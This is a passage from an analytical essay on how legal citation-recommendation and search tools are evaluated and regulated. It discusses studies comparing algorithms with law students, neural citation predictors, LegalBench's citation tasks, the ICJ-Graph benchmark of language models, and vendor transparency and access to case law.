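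In another respect the test is too easy. The source text is a finished opinion whose author had already found the cited cases and probably borrowed some of their language. Deleting the citations leaves that language in place. The algorithm would probably do worse for a lawyer starting a new matter, who may have only a client's account of what happened.

The collection is also unusual. Supreme Court justices cite their own court's precedents heavily, but most lawyers also need statutes, regulations and lower court decisions, which the algorithm could not return.

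### Comparing the algorithm with law students

For a second test, Dadgostari and colleagues gave seven second- and third-year law students the same ten randomly chosen Supreme Court cases and asked each student to find ten "similar" cases for each, using any search tools they liked. The students decided for themselves what "similar" meant, and the researchers asked them not to discuss it with one another. The researchers then ran the three strategies on the same task, this time also letting them return opinions later than the source case, as the students could.

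Any two students could agree on at most 100 cases, ten for each source case. Most pairs agreed on between 20 and 50, and individual students' averages ranged from 27 to 38. The adaptive strategy's lists shared an average of 17 cases with the students' lists, compared with 9 for the covering strategy and 6 for proximity. Two random sets of lists would share about 0.1 cases on average.

Dadgostari and colleagues point out that the adaptive strategy sometimes agreed with a student nearly as much as the students agreed with one another. On average, though, its agreement with students was only about 45 to 63 percent as high as their agreement with one another. It's impressive that the strategy predicted students' choices at all, since they had trained it to predict judges' citations. The result suggests that the cases judges cite and the cases students consider similar have a good deal in common.

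The algorithm also had less information than the students. It used only word frequencies, with the source case's citations removed, while the students could read the whole case and look up everything it cited. An algorithm with the same information might have come closer. But access to the citations may also explain some of the students' agreement with each other, since two students who both picked cases cited in the source opinion would tend to overlap even if neither had thought much about similarity.

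The researchers deliberately kept the instruction loose to see how much students would agree because of their shared legal education, without coaching. This makes the experiment a rare direct measurement of convergence, and the level was fairly low. Two students given the same case typically shared about three of their ten results. Even that agreement is hard to explain, because the students chose their own tools and Mart's study found large differences between databases. Two students who both used Westlaw might agree partly because Westlaw ranked the same cases first.

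Finding similar cases also differs from finding authority for an argument. A lawyer may need a case with very different facts that states a helpful rule, and may have no use for the most similar case if it is no longer good law. Students also had to list exactly ten cases, which probably lowered agreement because they had to fill the last few places even when only three or four cases stood out.

The test used seven students and ten source cases, so the exact averages could easily change in a larger study. The order of the three strategies is more convincing because it matches the order in the citation test. Neither test shows how the algorithm would compare with experienced lawyers, or whether lawyers who used it would write better briefs.

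The law review article by Livermore and colleagues also presents an algorithm, and its abstract describes "a multi-year, interdisciplinary effort" to build it from "human-generated data". This description fits the adaptive strategy, which learned from judges' citations. The abstract does not mention a newer version or a second group of searchers.

### Later models for recommending citations

Other researchers soon replaced topic models with neural networks that processed words in order. In *Context-Aware Legal Citation Recommendation using Deep Learning*, Huang, Low and colleagues (2021) used 324,309 decisions of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears more than 50,000 appeals a year about benefits for disabled veterans. Their networks took 256 tokens (words or parts of words) from a decision as input and predicted the first authority cited in the next 128. The table shows how often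 the correct authority appeared among each method's top suggestions.

| Method | Top 1 (%) | Top 5 (%) | Top 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always suggest the most popular authorities | 1.7 | 7.4 | 26.4 |
| Use the other citations in the draft | 10.2 | 25.5 | 45.4 |
| Match the wording before earlier citations | 16.4 | 41.1 | 66.2 |
| Neural network trained from scratch (BiLSTM) | 65.2 | 81.8 | 91.1 |
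| Neural network pretrained on general English (RoBERTa) | 65.6 | 82.8 | 91.7 |

The first row gives a kind of baseline that the Supreme Court test lacked. Ranking authorities by popularity alone put the right one in the top 20 about a quarter of the time. The neural networks did far better, and pretraining on general English added very little. Adding the year, the type of claim and the judge as inputs also made almost no difference, perhaps because the text already contained much of this information.

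These scores can't be compared directly with the adaptive strategy's 19 percent. Veterans' appeals are a narrow field, and many decisions reuse long passages of standard wording, including citations. The text just before a citation often paraphrases the cited source, and Huang and colleagues found that prediction became harder when the citation could be further away. The adaptive strategy predicted a whole opinion's citations from its overall mix of topics.

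The same caution applies to the comparison in *AutoLAW* (Mahari 2021) between its own precision of 72 percent and the adaptive strategy's 19 percent. Mahari trained a language model on federal court opinions to predict which passage from an earlier case a judge was about to quote. The correct passage was among the model's top ten suggestions 96 percent of the time. But its options were limited to the 5,000 most frequently cited passages, which are less than 0.5 percent of all cited passages and account for 19 percent of citations. Mahari also gave it the words on both sides of the missing quotation. When every passage counted equally, instead of in proportion to its frequency, precision fell to 58 percent.

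Models of this kind can only suggest authorities from a fixed list, which matters for convergence. Huang and colleagues removed any authority that appeared fewer than 20 times in the training decisions, so their model can't suggest a new or rarely cited case, however relevant it is. The adaptive strategy favoured famous cases, but it could in principle return any earlier opinion in its collection.

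Later work has continued to search for passages, using larger collections. *When Machines Speak* (2026) describes finding the exact supporting passage as much harder than finding the right case, since a decision may run to hundreds of pages. *Evaluating LLM-based Approaches to Legal Citation Prediction* (2024) tested several methods on about 55,000 examples from Australian law, with 18,677 different citations to choose from. Language models working alone scored near zero. The best methods combined a search of the collection with a second model trained to reorder the results, but still fell nearly 50 percent short of a perfect score.

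## How legal search tools can be evaluated and regulated

Testers have to decide what counts as a right answer before they can score a tool, and all of these scores depend on that choice. They usually counted whatever a judge had cited, but in one experiment they counted whatever law students had picked.

Livermore and Rockmore approached evaluation through Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a good benchmark of machine intelligence would be whether a person conversing with a machine could tell it from a human. Turing adapted the idea from a party game in which a guest exchanges notes with a hidden player and tries to guess the player's gender. *The Law Search Turing Test* opens with later challenges, in which the aim became to beat a person at checkers, chess, *Jeopardy!*, Go or poker instead of passing for one. One of the two authors calls these "Terminator tests".

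Law search is hard to turn into a Terminator test because, unlike Go, it has no rules that determine whether one list of cases is better than another. If relevance means what lawyers accept as relevant, a machine could outperform any single lawyer by predicting the profession's view more accurately, but it could not outperform the profession as a whole.

That leaves Turing's original kind of test. In a simple version, a machine and several lawyers would each answer the same legal question with a list of authorities, and an experienced lawyer would try to pick out the machine's list from the unnamed lists. The student experiment came close to this, but it used a count of shared cases instead of a judge. On average, the algorithm shared far fewer cases with the students than they shared with one another, so it would have failed.

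Passing the test would show that a machine searches like a lawyer, but not that it searches well. A machine that missed a relevant statute could still pass if the lawyers had all missed it too. A machine could also fail because it searched better than the lawyers did. Livermore and Rockmore quote expert players who called the play of DeepMind's AlphaZero program "alien" and "inhuman". In Go that was a compliment, because the program won. A legal search program that found a perfect precedent nobody had heard of would fail the test, because the result would reveal that it was a machine.

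### Three standards and an overlooked precedent

Suppose a company's rental scooters keep blocking a shop's doorway and the shop sues. Lawyers in that state always cite the same four modern cases on obstruction. A 1911 decision about a delivery firm that left its carts outside a bakery is still good law and fits the facts better than any of the four, but nobody has cited it for 80 years. Tool A returns the four modern cases, while Tool B returns three of them and the 1911 decision.

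Tool A scores 4 out of 4 for agreement with human searchers, and Tool B scores 3. Testing whether the tools recover the citations in real opinions gives the same result, because judges mostly cite what lawyers cite to them. Under both standards, Tool B loses a point for the most useful result on either list.

Experts who read each result would do better if they graded how useful each case is, which would put Tool B ahead. If they only marked cases as relevant or irrelevant, both tools would score 4 out of 4. Experts who see only Tool A's list may never learn that anything is missing from it. Researchers in information retrieval address this by pooling the results of several tools and searchers and having people judge everything in the pool, but this still misses any case that no tool or searcher finds.

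Expert judgment is also expensive and somewhat unreliable, as the moderate agreement among Mart's research assistants showed. Some experts would dismiss a 1911 case about carts as a curiosity. I would still rely most on expert judgment, because it is the only one of the three standards under which the cart case can count in Tool B's favour.

The standards also give different results when the law changes. If the state's highest court overruled one of the four modern cases last month, a test based on older opinions would still give a tool credit for returning it, but an expert who checked the case's later history would not.

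A third tool, Tool C, might return three of the modern cases and one that doesn't exist. A citation test would give it 3 out of 4, the same as Tool B, even though the cart case might win the lawsuit and the invented case could get the lawyer fined. A test of AI research products therefore needs to count separately the authorities that are invented and the real ones that don't support the statements they accompany. A computer can detect invented authorities by checking a complete database, but a person has to read a case to tell whether it supports a statement. If declining to answer and inventing an authority both score zero, developers who want a higher score also have an incentive to build tools that guess.

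### The citation tasks in LegalBench

Livermore and Rockmore helped to write *LegalBench*, a widely available test. Two of its 162 tasks concern citations, and Hazy Research's web pages for them, *citation_prediction_open* and *citation prediction classification*, list Livermore and Rockmore as the source.

In the open task, the model reads a sentence from an opinion and names the case that best supports it. Hazy Research defines the "best" case as the one the federal court cited, so the court's choice always counts as correct. The task is limited to quotations with a single citation, but some of these still have more than one good answer. One example in *LegalBench* is a sentence about how courts construe exclusions in insurance policies strictly against the insurer. That is a stock phrase in insurance law, and many other cases support it, but a model that named one of them would get no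 credit.

In the classification task, the model must decide whether a case supports a sentence. The task has 110 pairs, which match each of the 55 sentences once with the case the court cited and once with a case drawn at random from the rest. Guessing would get about half right. The random pairing also makes many of the mismatches easy to spot. One pairs *United States v. Pearce* with a sentence about when environmental plaintiffs have suffered an injury that lets them sue. A model might reject that pair from the case name alone, since it looks like a criminal prosecution. Lawyers face the harder problem of choosing between two cases that both concern environmental plaintiffs.

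The description of the tasks repeats almost every point of the group's theory, except that convergence now occurs when "competent members" of the legal community find the same sources. The word "competent" brings back the judgment of quality that a purely sociological definition leaves out, because somebody has to decide who is competent. The description also suggests that a system that succeeded at the task could determine whether existing law supports a proposition. That goes too far, because a model can learn which case a court prefers to cite without being able to tell whether the case supports the point.

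*Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (2025) cites warnings against trusting the exam-style evaluations common in machine learning, including a remark by Kapoor and colleagues that "it is not a lawyer's job to answer bar exam questions all day." Predicting citations is closer to legal work than answering bar exam questions is, but a lawyer doesn't receive a polished sentence with one blank to fill.

### Predicting what the World Court will cite

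A newer benchmark gives models less information than the earlier Supreme Court test, which was easier than real research because models saw the finished opinion. It uses documents from the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states and gives advisory opinions to United Nations bodies. Wannasiwaporn, Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *ICJ-Graph*, linked 6,396 of the Court's documents to the cases, legal provisions and UN resolutions they cite. They chose one decision from each of 199 cases and asked five language models to predict its citations without seeing its text. The models received the parties, their claims, the stage of the proceedings and the year, or the legal questions if the Court was giving advice.

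In one condition, each model answered from memory. In another, it searched the collection with general database queries and text search. In the third, it used tools built for citation research, such as one that looks up a case and another that finds a treaty article. The searches returned only documents dated before the decision.

The scores below are F1 scores for citations to cases. F1 combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. It is twice the number of correct citations, divided by the number the model predicted plus the number the Court made. For example, if a model predicts 10 cases for a decision that cites 20, and 6 of the predictions are correct, its score is 12 divided by 30, or 0.40.

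| Model | From memory | General search | Citation tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.372 | 0.397 | 0.415 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.341 | 0.359 | 0.395 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.277 | 0.348 | 0.388 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.334 | 0.356 | 0.378 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.146 | 0.172 | 0.222 |

Every model scored highest on cases when it had citation tools. Working from memory, GPT-5 mini scored below 0.179, the score for always naming the 18 most-cited cases. The strongest model gained only 0.043 from the citation tools, perhaps partly because its training data already included many of the decisions. Wannasiwaporn and colleagues could hide later documents from the search tools but could not remove them from a model's memory.

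The best score of 0.415 looks low, but it is hard to judge how low because the benchmark gives no credit for relevant cases the Court did not cite, and its answer key has errors. Software extracted the citations, and when Wannasiwaporn and colleagues checked 125 of the links to cases by hand, they could confirm 109. The other 16 came from phrases such as "the 1996 Judgment" that did not name a case. The test also left out the strongest models available in late 2026.

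In the two search conditions, a model could name a provision or resolution only if the search results included it, and it needed retrieved evidence for each case. These rules are a useful precaution because they stop a model from inventing sources, though it could still choose a real one that is irrelevant to the dispute.

The collection also keeps the parties' written filings and oral arguments separate from the Court's decisions, so a researcher could compare the authorities that lawyers offered with those the Court adopted. A case that both sides relied on is probably relevant even if the Court never mentioned it, and a better test would give a model some credit for finding it.

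### When lawyers rely on the tool being tested

Agreement with lawyers is a test of a search tool only if the lawyers reached their answers without it. Suppose a tool lists ten cases for a question, and lawyers who each pick ten cases on their own typically choose three of the same ones. After their firm buys the tool, each lawyer takes five cases from its list and finds five more independently, which match the list at the old rate of three in ten. The average overlap rises from 3 cases to 6.5, even though the tool has not changed.

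A psychologist would call the second figure contaminated, but the group's definition of relevance makes that objection harder to raise. If lawyers and judges come to accept the tool's suggestions, those suggestions are relevant under the definition, and the tool's prediction has come true partly because the tool made it. An observer can easily record this, but a lawyer deciding whether to buy the tool, or a regulator deciding whether to trust it, needs to know whether the profession would have accepted the same cases if the tool had not suggested them.

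The most direct way to evaluate a legal search tool is to have some lawyers search without it and compare their results with the tool's list. This takes time, and it gets harder as the tool spreads. Lawyers who have used it for years will remember cases it showed them, and a rival database may have been trained on the same citations.

Old opinions offer an easier comparison because language models could not have influenced what the Supreme Court cited in 1960. But the 1960 opinion was probably in the model's training data, as with the World Court's older decisions, so the model's answer may come from recall rather than research. The opinions in *LegalBench* date from after January 1, 2023, because most models at the time had not trained on anything from that year. Hazy Research notes that anyone can rebuild the task from newer opinions for newer models. That keeps the test opinions out of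 the models' training data, but lawyers and judges increasingly have AI tools available when they write briefs and opinions, so newer opinions are more likely to have been shaped by those tools.

I don't think any choice of date avoids both problems. Expert judgment helps if the experts don't know which tool produced each case and have to explain how each case bears on the question. They may still share the profession's blind spots, but they can't simply defer to the first result.

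Testers could also use known mistakes to evaluate a search tool. Sometimes a court or a losing party discovers after a decision that everyone overlooked an important authority, as happened with the military statute in *Kennedy v. Louisiana*. Testers could collect such cases, give the tool only the papers filed before the decision, and see whether it finds the missing source. They would have to use recent cases or fictional versions, since a model's training data may include discussion of the famous ones. The set would be small and limited to omissions that somebody eventually noticed. But a tool couldn't score well by repeating the lawyers' citations, because the lawyers missed the source.

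### Who controls the tools

On the UVA Law podcast, vice dean Leslie Kendrick asked Livermore about the new intermediaries that legal technology creates, including the programmers who design and control online dispute systems and research tools. Livermore responded by asking who holds this power, whether they are accountable and the right people to hold it, whether the public is aware of them, and whether the system is "transparent in any meaningful way."

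Livermore also discussed biased data in criminal sentencing, and thought the real problem was bias that enters subtly, without anyone knowing. Legal search has a similar problem, because a lawyer can read every case on a list without knowing which cases the tool left out.

In their law review article, Livermore and colleagues consider how policymakers can manage the challenges of machine-learning search. Possible measures include disclosure, independent testing and open access to legal data.

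Vendors already disclose a little about how they rank results. According to Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *mysterious search algorithms* (2023), Westlaw's ranking uses citations, its index numbers and how later courts have treated a case, and its algorithm runs more than sixty queries to find alternative terms and frequently cited documents. Lexis Advance considers, among other factors, how often the search terms appear and how close together they are. Fastcase uses sixteen factors. Knowing the factors helps somewhat. A lawyer who knows that Lexis boosts landmark cases can be suspicious when a famous but unrelated decision tops the results, but still can't tell how much each factor counts.

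The ABA Journal argues that secrecy makes it hard for lawyers to choose the best product, and that their lack of understanding also holds back improvements to the algorithms. Vendors can reply that rivals would copy a published formula. Web search companies have another reason for secrecy, which is that website owners would use the formula to raise their pages in the rankings. This reason is weaker for case law, because judges have little reason to write opinions that rank well on Westlaw. It is stronger for articles and commentary, which law firms publish partly to attract clients.

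Full disclosure might not help much, because few lawyers could learn anything from the millions of numbers inside a neural network. A plain statement of what each database contains and a notice when the ranking changes would be more useful to them, and neither would reveal much to a competitor. If researchers had known that "All Federal Cases" excluded military courts, they would at least have had a reason to look elsewhere.

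Independent testing can measure what a product does without revealing how it works, but it takes a lot of work. Mart's comparison of six databases covered 3,000 results, which would take 250 hours to read at five minutes each. Testing an AI product that writes answers takes more work, because someone must also check whether each authority supports the sentence it is cited for. Vendors could fairly complain that the findings were out of date after the next software update, or that 50 searches can't represent all of legal research. And if the questions are public, a vendor can tune its product to them.

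A tester could meet the last objection by keeping each set of questions secret until the results are out, then publishing it and writing a new set. Courts, law schools and large firms could start this without new legislation by refusing to buy products whose makers won't allow such tests. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* points out that a person can lose money or even liberty because of bad legal advice, which seems a good enough reason to pay for the reading. A product could have a good average score and still make a disastrous omission in one case, so testers should publish the worst failures as well as the average.

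Open access to the law would make testing easier, because an outsider can't tell what a tool has missed without a collection to check it against. It would also help new companies compete. In *Gatekeepers of Law*, Blakely, a federal judicial clerk, describes Westlaw and LexisNexis as a duopoly that has dominated legal research since a series of mergers in the 1990s. Blakely reports that Lexis charges up to $469 for a single search and that the federal courts also charge high fees for records that should be available to everyone. Many lawyers pay by subscription instead, but a member of the public with one question may face the full price.

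Even with free access to opinions, a newcomer would lack some of what the two companies have. West began in the late 1800s by collecting opinions that courts issued haphazardly, and it added summaries and an index that its editors still maintain. Requiring West to share this work would weaken its incentive to continue it. Opening only the courts' own documents would avoid that problem, but governments would have to replace any fees the courts now depend on.

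Privacy is a more serious difficulty. Wannasiwaporn and colleagues released their collection without removing personal information. They acknowledge that it includes testimony under cross-examination and, in cases about alleged atrocities, may describe identifiable people in detail. They also found that the World Court's rules let the public read the parties' filings but don't clearly allow reuse. Judges may object to scrutiny as well. Newswise lists a June 2019 report that France had banned analytics of judges, with prison terms of up to five years. Newswise also includes a warning from Rockmore that predictive analytics could entrench existing biases.

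These are good reasons to redact some records and restrict some uses, but weaker reasons to charge high fees, because anyone who pays can still read about the same witnesses and judges.
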